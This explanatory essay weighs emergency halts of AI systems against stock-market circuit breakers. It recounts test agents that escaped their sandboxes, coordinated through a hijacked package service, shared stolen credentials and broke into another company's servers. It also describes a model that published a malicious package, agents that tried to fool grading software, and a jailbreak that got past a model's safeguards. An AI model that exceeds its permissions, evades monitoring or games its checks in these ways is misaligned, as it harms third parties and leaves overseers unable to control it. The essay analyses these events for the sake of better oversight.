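On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped, so it continued. The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and for another week they used it to run commands and share credentials (passwords and digital keys).

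OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that signs of hacking looked normal, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack. A market-wide trading halt does not allow that kind of judgement.

The next halt began when the agents overloaded the package service and it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an administrator account that no employee had authorised. They took the service offline, kept its storage for the investigation and revoked the agents' credentials. This cut off the agents' message board and their route to the internet.

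OpenAI had a rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours after it opened the incident. The company blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, removed a credential that many agents shared, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Three attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

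OpenAI had repaired the service but had not removed the agents' reasons for misusing it. The test still contained the unsolved tasks. The research model had been trained while the first message board and the internet access were available, and OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced such behaviour. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although the people who responded on 27 June had seen the message board.

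When the tests resumed, nothing pushed back against the agents in the way that returning buyers had steadied the futures market in 2010.

### The five days at Hugging Face

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Many of the actions passed through machines belonging to other companies' customers.

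On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, another agent obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, the live machines that run its services. The first command ran on one of those machines at 16:07. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers. By the end, they had run code on 41 production machines and downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

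Hugging Face ended the intrusion on its side by closing the way in, removing the agents' access, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The disclosure, published on 16 July, dates the response only to "earlier this week", which fits the last recovered action on Monday 13 July.

These measures kept the agents out of Hugging Face but did not stop them from running, since Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's machines. The agents were still active on OpenAI's research systems six days later.

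Hugging Face could not ask OpenAI to stop the agents either, because it did not know whose they were. On 16 July it thought the attacker might have used a commercial or open-weight model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it did not know they were behind the attack. A stock exchange can both see a fall in prices and stop the trading that causes it.

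### OpenAI's own halt

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in the research systems. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent had solved the task it was working on.

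Stopping the runs left accounts and message storage in place. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. The same day, OpenAI blocked all new launches of ExploitGym and cut the research machines' access to outside networks.

This cleanup mattered because on 19 July agents running a different research model had found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Halting only the model that had attacked Hugging Face would not have prevented that.

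OpenAI also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its agents were responsible.

By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and models derived from it. But on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family, which was still running with little traffic.

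OpenAI took ten days to get from the first stopped run to the last known version, even though it controlled the machines and nobody was hiding anything. An exchange can halt every stock at once partly because it has a complete list of them, but OpenAI had no equally reliable list of what was running. It is now building tools to find and stop tests across the company by agent, workload or type of test.

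### If OpenAI had stopped earlier

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of recovered actions for each day: 3,779 on 9 July, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and finally 1,130. They allow a rough estimate of what an earlier halt would have cut off.

| If every agent had stopped at the end of | Share of actions avoided | What the agents would already have had |
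|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 79 per cent | Control of another company's test application, and leaked credentials for an outside storage account |
| 10 July | 72 per cent | Also the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users |
| 11 July | 29 per cent | Also access to production machines, and credentials for Hugging Face's private network |
| 12 July | 6 per cent | Also private data, and credentials for databases and staff messaging |

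The share of actions is a poor measure of harm. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports Hugging Face's statement that most of the actions failed, and the most damaging steps took only a few hours. A halt on the evening of 10 July would have kept the agents out of the production systems. Even a halt at the end of 12 July would have stopped them from downloading Hugging Face's source code, which they did shortly before 1 a.m. on the 13th.

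Halting the agents would probably have ended most of the activity, because every new decision they made required a model running on OpenAI's chips. The agents had placed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that regularly collected instructions, but nobody would have been writing new ones once the agents stopped. The program would have stayed until Hugging Face removed it, though it could have done much less harm.

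The pause from 5 to 7 July is the best evidence that an earlier halt might not have prevented the break-in. It was a real halt, and the break-in happened after it anyway. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June and made similar repairs before restarting, the agents might well have found another way out. The halt would have had to last until somebody understood why agents kept leaving the test environment.

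The halt would also have had to cover more than the run that set off the alert. The agents that reached the internet in May were in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym, and those that later broke into Hugging Face came from several separate runs.

A halt would not have made the stolen credentials useless either. The 14 users' credentials were public before the agents found them, so anyone else could have used them. The production credentials worked until Hugging Face replaced them, which OpenAI could not do. Because the agents had posted credentials on the message board, restarting the tests without deleting the board would have given the next group of agents access to them.

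An early halt would probably have prevented most of the damage if it had covered all the cyber tests and lasted more than a couple of days. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring uses software to check the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. The claim is plausible, since the models often wrote openly about what they were doing, even when trying to fool the grading software. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and people investigated the 27 June alert but let the run continue.

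### When the agent has already left something behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much faster to an incident of its own. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all related tests.

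Stopping the agent prevented further actions but could not withdraw the proposed change, which was already on somebody else's platform. The project's maintainers could still have accepted it by mistake.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had released a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python software. The package ran on 15 systems, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

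A package like this is ordinary software that runs without the model or Anthropic's chips. Switching off every copy of Mythos 5 would have left the package on the index and on any machine that had installed it. The index's operators can prevent new downloads by deleting it, but the owner of each affected system has to find and remove the installed copy. This is more like recalling a faulty product than halting a market, and it is slow if the owners don't know they have the package.

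### When people are running the attack

In the cases at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, no person wanted the attack to continue, but a group did in the spying campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025 that the group, which it believes worked for the Chinese state, was using Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies. The group had got into a small number of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

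The ban ended the group's use of those accounts and probably slowed the campaign, because Claude had done most of the work. But the operators kept whatever data and credentials they had already copied. They could also open new accounts under other names or continue with another company's model.

Switching models has become easier since then. By AISI's estimate of the lag, open-weight models in mid-2026 are roughly as good at cyber tasks as closed models were last winter, and probably better than anything the group could have used in September 2025. A similar group could now run its agents on a private copy of one, which no provider can switch off.

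A ban also has a drawback that a trading halt lacks. While the attackers used Claude, Anthropic could see what they were doing and whom they were attacking. Once they moved to a private model, nobody outside the group could see this. That is a reason to warn the victims at the same time as closing the accounts, as Anthropic did, so they can change their passwords before the attackers return. Losing sight of the attackers is a weak reason to leave the accounts open, because they would keep breaking into networks while the provider watched.

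### What an emergency stop must reach

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, responded in August to the summer's incidents. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said in a statement that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough". On 20 August the centre published interim advice for organisations that run autonomous agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Formal guidance will replace it.

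The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on its agents immediately. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, this may require restricting network access and disconnecting the agent from the machines that run the model, as well as ending the agent's own process.

Each of these measures stops something different. An agent's process is the program that passes the model's instructions to tools such as a command line. If someone ends it, programs it started may keep running. Cutting the network keeps those programs from reaching anyone outside, but doesn't stop programs already on other people's machines. Breaking the connection to the model leaves the programs on those outside machines without new instructions, unless they can reach another model.

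All three measures would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents were acting partly through outside machines, but none can take back an instruction that another system has already received. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment order. Stopping the agent may not cancel the order, so the business still has to find out whether the payment went through.

Stolen credentials are another gap. The NCSC advises keeping credentials short-lived and giving each agent only those its task requires. Like an expiring chip licence, a credential that expires after an hour becomes useless even if nobody remembers to revoke it. The access keys that OpenAI's agents obtained for the internal package service on 9 July were valid for a year.

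The NCSC also wants outsiders to be able to tell whose agents they are dealing with, for instance from identifying information in the agents' messages. This might have helped Hugging Face contact OpenAI during the attack. Such information would have been less reliable once the agents sent their traffic through other people's machines, although Hugging Face's investigators did find the name of OpenAI's package server in their evidence.

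Another suggestion is to start by running experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and to allow night and weekend work only once the controls have proved effective. The warnings at OpenAI on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came at a weekend, as did the worst of the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

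### The 30-minute rule

The most severe alerts from OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning and actions now page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity that triggered it. This reverses the approach staff took on 27 June, when they looked for a reason to stop the activity.

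If the rule had applied to the alert on 19 July, it would have required staff to pause the tests well before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. The alert came at 12:03, and even if it had taken half an hour to reach the right people, they would have had to pause the tests by about 13:00.

What would have happened on 27 June is less certain. The staff on call had established that the scanning was real and that ExploitGym agents had caused it. They would have had to pause the run if an alert counts as false only when the reported activity did not happen. If an alert also counts as false when the activity seems normal for a hacking test, they could have made the same decision as before. OpenAI is writing definitions of what requires escalation, and its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Both occurred on 27 June, so staff applying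 those definitions strictly would have paused the run.

Thirty minutes would have been fast enough for the July attack, because more than eleven hours passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's production credentials and the first command on its machines. A more capable model might need much less time. The rule also depends on people answering a page and being able to stop the right tests. OpenAI says it is working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly.

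## Whether the damage can be undone

A late halt can still be useful if somebody can repair the damage already done. After a flash crash, returning buyers do most of the repair without anyone organising it.

### Why prices come back

Suppose a company's shares are worth about $50, judging by its profits, and a fund has to sell a million of them within minutes. Only a few investors are waiting to buy at close to $50. Once the fund has sold to them, it has to accept $45, then $40. The company still has the same factories and customers, so its shares are now cheap. A trading halt gives investors time to notice this, and those who do will buy until the price is back near $50.

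If one of the factories has burned down, the shares may really be worth only $40. A halt still lets investors read the news before they trade, but nobody has a reason to pay $50 afterwards.

March 2020 was much closer to the burned factory. The exchanges reviewed that month's four market-wide halts in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which gives these figures for the S&P 500:

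| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0 per cent down | 7.6 per cent down |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6 per cent down | 9.5 per cent down |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2 per cent down | 12 per cent down |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8 per cent down | 5.2 per cent down |

Each halt began after the index had fallen about 7 per cent, and each time it later fell further. The big rises came on days without a halt. On 17 March, for example, the index gained 6 per cent when the Federal Reserve announced emergency lending and the White House backed direct payments to households. The index reached its lowest close on 23 March, about a third below its February peak, which it did not regain until August.

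The halts may have done some good anyway. The Working Group found that prices varied less from second to second after trading resumed, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. But both bodies represent the businesses that run the halts, and nobody can test how prices would have moved on those four days without a halt.

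Hui Chen, an MIT professor who studies trading halts, is more sceptical. He saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning in March 2020 and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts, Vereckey reports. His research also suggests that a halt can deepen a fall, because investors who expect one rush to sell first. China abolished its market-wide halt, introduced in January 2016 with a 5 per cent threshold, after it was triggered on two of its first four days. The Working Group found no such effect in the United States. It notes that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March, then began to recover before reaching the threshold for a halt. A single day is little evidence, but Chen's evidence also has a weakness, because prices swing more in any large fall, whether or not a halt is near.

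So even in the stock market, a halt undoes damage only when the fall was a mistake.

### Cancelling a trade

Exchanges can also reverse a trade by legal decision, regardless of what prices do next. They did this after the 2010 crash, and again on a smaller scale in March 2020, when the options exchanges used their rules on obvious errors to cancel about 5,000 trades executed after the four halts had begun. CME, the futures exchange, halted trading manually about a minute after each halt began. About 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes, and CME did not cancel any of those trades.

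An exchange can cancel trades because its records show every trade and its members have agreed in advance to accept its decisions. After 2010 the SEC also required a single audit trail covering orders on all US stock exchanges. Cancellation is also easier because trades take time to settle. Buyers and sellers exchanged shares for money three business days after a trade in 2010, and now do so after one, so an exchange that acts the same evening can cancel a trade before any shares or money change hands.

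Even so, a cancellation can hurt someone who acted on the trade in the meantime. Suppose a stock was at $50 at 2:40 p.m., and during the crash a trader bought 100 shares at $15 and resold them at $45 a few minutes later. The exchange cancels the purchase because $15 is 70 per cent below the earlier price, but the resale stands. The trader now has to deliver 100 shares he doesn't own. If he buys them at $48, he loses $300 instead of making $3,000.

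After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had nothing like an exchange's records. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, it reconstructed the attack largely from logs that the agents had left on a machine belonging to another company's customer. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, but often left the keys behind. A more careful attacker would have left less evidence. Hugging Face also didn't know who the other party was until 20 July. No authority could have declared the intrusion void, and each company could repair only its own systems.

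### Three classes of AI damage

Damage from an AI system is restorable if someone can undo it, compensable if no one can undo it but money can make up for the loss, and permanent otherwise. One incident can cause all three kinds, as the July intrusion did.

Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of a news story. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the machines, and staff struggled to tell it apart from software that hides an intruder. Whenever they were in doubt, they rebuilt the machine, which they could do because they had clean copies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing machines instead of repairing them among the things that worked.

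Hugging Face also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. One agent had changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed before the change reached any live system. If the change had gone into software that customers install, Hugging Face could have repaired its own copy, but thousands of customers could still have had the changed version installed.

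Backups can restore deleted data. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. The agent told him that the data could not be recovered, but he recovered it when he tried.

Hugging Face could be compensated for the staff time it spent on the incident. Many of its approximately 200 employees worked around the clock. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, which developers and researchers could use to build better defences. He did not ask for damages. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. In early August Delangue said that talks were going well and that he had no wish to sue, according to the Russian news site iXBT's *Hugging Face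 потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

The $100 million would mostly benefit other people, so it is a poor guide to what the intrusion cost Hugging Face. Delangue presented the attack as a problem for the whole industry, but Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a badly configured test environment. If they are right, this looks more like an ordinary case of one company's mistake harming another, and the company that made the mistake should pay. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability for autonomous agents as an unresolved question.

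Compensation is simpler when the loss has a price and everyone knows who caused it. In the sensor example, the 200 firms each overpaid by about $2,000, and the invoices show which supplier received the money, so a refund would settle the matter.

The copying of private data can't be undone. OpenAI reports that the agents took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account, as well as the four private code repositories. OpenAI can delete its own copies, but the agents had also put some private data on public pages. Hugging Face could take those pages down, but it might not know whether a stranger had already saved them.

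Whether the harm from copied data can be undone depends on what was copied. A copied password becomes worthless once its owner changes it, but nobody can change a patient's diagnosis after a hospital's records leak. Hugging Face was fairly lucky, since the only customer content it found the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain hacking exercises and their solutions. Test makers can write new exercises. But Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs does not prove that no data left. A stock exchange doesn't have this problem, because it records every trade made on it.

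Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, for the same reason that copying data can't. Deaths can't be undone either. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber quickly suspended its road tests in every city, which prevented further accidents, but only a stop before the collision could have saved her. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but Uber had disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour.

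### When the halt has to come

A market halt can use the damage as its trigger. Trading stops only after the S&P 500 has fallen 7 per cent, which is acceptable because a fall caused by panic can still reverse. Someone who sells at the bottom loses money, but the buyer now has the shares.

The same approach works for some AI damage. A firm can set a spending limit that stops a purchasing agent only after it has wasted a few thousand dollars, because the firm can absorb or recover the loss. The approach fails when the damage is permanent, because a halt triggered by the first loss can prevent only later ones. If a halt under the AI Kill Switch Act had to wait for ten deaths, one of the Act's grounds for it, the halt could not save those ten people.

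Copying leaves especially little time. These are the times needed to send three files of very different sizes, assuming the connection runs at full speed:

| What the agent copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 16-megabyte archive, like one the agents took in July | About 1 second | A fraction of a second |
| The 731-megabyte file | About 1 minute | 6 seconds |
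| The weights of Kimi K3, 1.4 terabytes | 31 hours | Just over 3 hours |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule could interrupt a theft of weights, but it would be too slow to protect the smaller files if the alert came when copying began. Protecting those files would require an alert at an earlier sign, such as an agent reaching the internet when it shouldn't. There were many earlier signs in July, and the agents spent days looking for a way in before they copied anything from Hugging Face's private systems.

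A halt meant to prevent permanent damage has to come before the damage, so it must rely on warnings, which are often wrong. The stock market mostly avoids this problem because its rule doesn't need to predict anything. An AI provider has to choose between halting on weak evidence and accepting that some halts will come after the data is gone.

Companies can make the choice easier by making damage reversible in advance. A bank could hold an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, much as settlement gives an exchange time to cancel a trade. A halt that came 40 minutes late could then still stop the payments. A database could keep deleted records for 30 days, and a company could require a person to approve any large file transfer to an outside address. Delays and approvals slow the agent down, though, and all these measures work only for actions that pass through a system somebody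 controls.

### Starting the model again

Stopping an AI system is usually reversible, even when the system's effects are permanent, and this is a good reply to the worry about halting on weak evidence. The weights stay on disk, and the provider can load them again once it has found out what happened. Developers also save copies regularly during training, so stopping a training run loses only the work since the last copy.

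OpenAI handled its research model this way. It moved the saved versions from their original locations into restricted storage and began changing the encryption keys. It allows models to run again one workload at a time, with limits on network access and closer monitoring. If the company had shut the model down in June and later decided that it had overreacted, it could have resumed the tests and lost little except time.

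When damage can't be undone, halting early can be worthwhile even if most alerts are false. Suppose one alert in twenty is real, each pause lasts two hours, and ignoring the real alert would let an agent copy a hospital's patient records. Pausing for all twenty loses 38 hours of testing to false alarms and prevents one irreversible leak. That is clearly worth it if the paused work is an internal test.

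The calculation is less clear when other people depend on the model. A provider can restore its service exactly as it was, but its customers can't get back the hours they spent without it. If a hospital is relying on the model to treat patients, the interruption itself can cause permanent harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may also leave a mess that restarting it doesn't fix.

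Saved weights also preserve whatever made the halt necessary. If training has taught a model to look for ways out of its test environment, it will still have that tendency when somebody loads it again. The provider can run it under tighter restrictions or go back to a version from before that training, but going back works only if the provider knows when the tendency appeared.

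## What stopping AI services costs

Halting training or testing mostly delays the developer's work. When a provider halts a service, the harm falls largely on its customers, and sometimes on people who have never used the model.

### Pausing training and tests

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026 on the latest models it was preparing to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). It began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so the pause cannot have delayed that release by much.

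Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October,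 because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

The direct cost of a training pause is idle hardware. If 100,000 H100-class chips sat idle for two weeks, the developer would waste roughly $30 million, assuming each chip costs about $31,000 and is written off over four years. The cost would be lower if the developer used the chips for other work. A leading developer can afford this, and nobody outside the company has to stop working.

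A developer may worry more about losing ground to rivals. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could restrict models after release, warns that a company that withdraws a model for safety may fall behind competitors that don't. Pausing training carries the same risk. A long pause in testing also creates a safety risk because it delays the discovery of dangerous abilities.

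### What outages cost

Accidents outside AI provide the best measurements of what happens when a widely used service stops. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Parametrix, a firm that models such losses for insurers, estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

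Halting an AI service would probably do less damage per customer than the CrowdStrike outage did, because the customers' computers would keep working. Recovery could still take a long time, as it did after CrowdStrike, because agents that stop halfway through a task can leave problems that someone has to fix.

Halting a data centre would have effects more like those of Amazon's cloud failure in October 2025. A fault in one group of data centres in Virginia caused about 15 hours of disruption to banks, messaging apps and games that had little in common except their reliance on Amazon's cloud.

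Some evidence about stopping an AI service comes from Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass internet blocks.

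The same two economists later studied more than 36,000 programmers and found a more mixed effect. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse at routine tasks. The 50 per cent figure therefore looks uncertain. It also comes from a time when ChatGPT mainly answered questions. Companies now have agents that carry out whole tasks, and a human may not be ready to take over when an agent stops.

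### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations that used it to find and fix security flaws. Three days later, Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide.

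Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US Commerce Department responded to their report with an export control, a legal tool for restricting foreign access to sensitive technology. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

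The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. New York time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By 9:59 p.m., requests to either model returned an error directing users to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to the newsletter *Grounded*.

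The government ordered Anthropic to block some users, but Anthropic could not separate them from the rest, so it halted service for everyone, a much wider halt than the order required. Users began seeing errors less than five hours after the order, which is fast for an unplanned halt.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026), and Fable 5 was back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

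The halt probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic tested weaker models on the same flaws and found that many could identify them. Every model it tried could write the demonstration code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, so anyone who wanted that code could have used one of those instead. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. But according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily check whether the government knew of something worse.

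More than 100 security specialists took Anthropic's side in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security. They argued that defenders needed such models to fix flaws before attackers found them, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media, "This suspension weakens defenses" (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Many signatories run or work for security companies, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome as well as relevant knowledge.

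### What users did without it

Most users could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which kept running. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, moved its customers' agents to Opus 4.8 automatically. Its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* adds that the agents would stay on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. After a week, developers were trying combinations of other models to match Fable 5 at a reasonable price, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief.

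The consultancy Gartner advised companies to decide which tasks could move to another approved model and to pause those where lower quality would be unacceptable, rather than accept Anthropic's automatic replacement for every task. This is sensible because a replacement that is good enough for drafting emails may make costly mistakes in a contract.

DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the National Security Agency, the main US electronic intelligence agency, also lost access. The European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted defenders, but learned that it could not. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports in *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* that some of the roughly 200 organisations in the programme kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

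The suspension caused a lot of frustration but no disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike's faulty update. This is weak evidence that halts do little harm, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it. Halting a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would be a much harder test of that claim.

Some of the disruption continued after the halt ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

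### Defenders without their tools

Hugging Face ran into filters like these in July while investigating a break-in. Its security software, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, had already detected the intrusion. The responders then needed to analyse the log of the agents' actions to establish the order of events, find out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

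Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis required submitting large amounts of the attackers' actual commands and code, and the providers' safety filters blocked those requests. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models, but *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) describes the one that refused as American.

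The responders switched to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Agents using it completed an analysis in hours that would normally have taken days. Running it in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

Delangue, its chief executive, told Forlini that in the middle of an attack "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". His business is built on open models, so he gains if companies agree. But Anthropic's own description of its filters supports his complaint. The Stack points out that two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless.

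The episode seems to confirm the worry that a general halt of commercial models would leave defenders without them while attackers kept using private copies. A halt might even be worse than a filter, because it would block all requests instead of only the ones that look like hacking. It could therefore also disable software that uses a hosted model to detect break-ins.

But Hugging Face's experience is limited evidence that a halt would leave defenders without the AI tools they need. Safety filters refused its responders' requests while the services were still running, and the responders quickly found a replacement. The attacking agents were running on OpenAI's machines, so a halt that covered OpenAI's research systems would have stopped them. A halt of public services alone would have hampered Hugging Face without affecting the attack. The concern about defenders is strongest when attackers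 use open-weight or stolen models.

Hugging Face also had specialists on its staff and hardware that could run a large model, advantages that most victims lack. A small hospital in the same position would probably have neither.

### Ways to make a halt cheaper

One remedy is to exempt defenders and other essential users. O'Brien and colleagues describe an imaginary company whose model is used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company limits how many requests each customer can send per hour, but exempts customers it has already listed as critical to safety, such as emergency services. It also contacts critical customers not on the list to help them move to another system.

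Project Glasswing shows that a developer can keep a list of vetted defenders, and that those defenders make good use of a strong model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious security flaws with Mythos Preview. But a list of about 200 organisations leaves out nearly every company that might be attacked, and a company attacked in the middle of the night can't easily apply for access then.

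Exemptions also let a criminal who steals an exempt organisation's credentials keep using the model during a halt. If the model itself is acting dangerously, its work for a power company may be the use that most needs to stop. Exemptions therefore suit emergencies in which customers are misusing a sound model.

Another remedy is for customers to keep a backup. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, security executives advise companies to list every AI model they use, work out which parts of the business depend on each one, and avoid relying on a single provider. The AI Kill Switch Act would have regulators consider an official backup, in which the provider moves customers to an earlier model.

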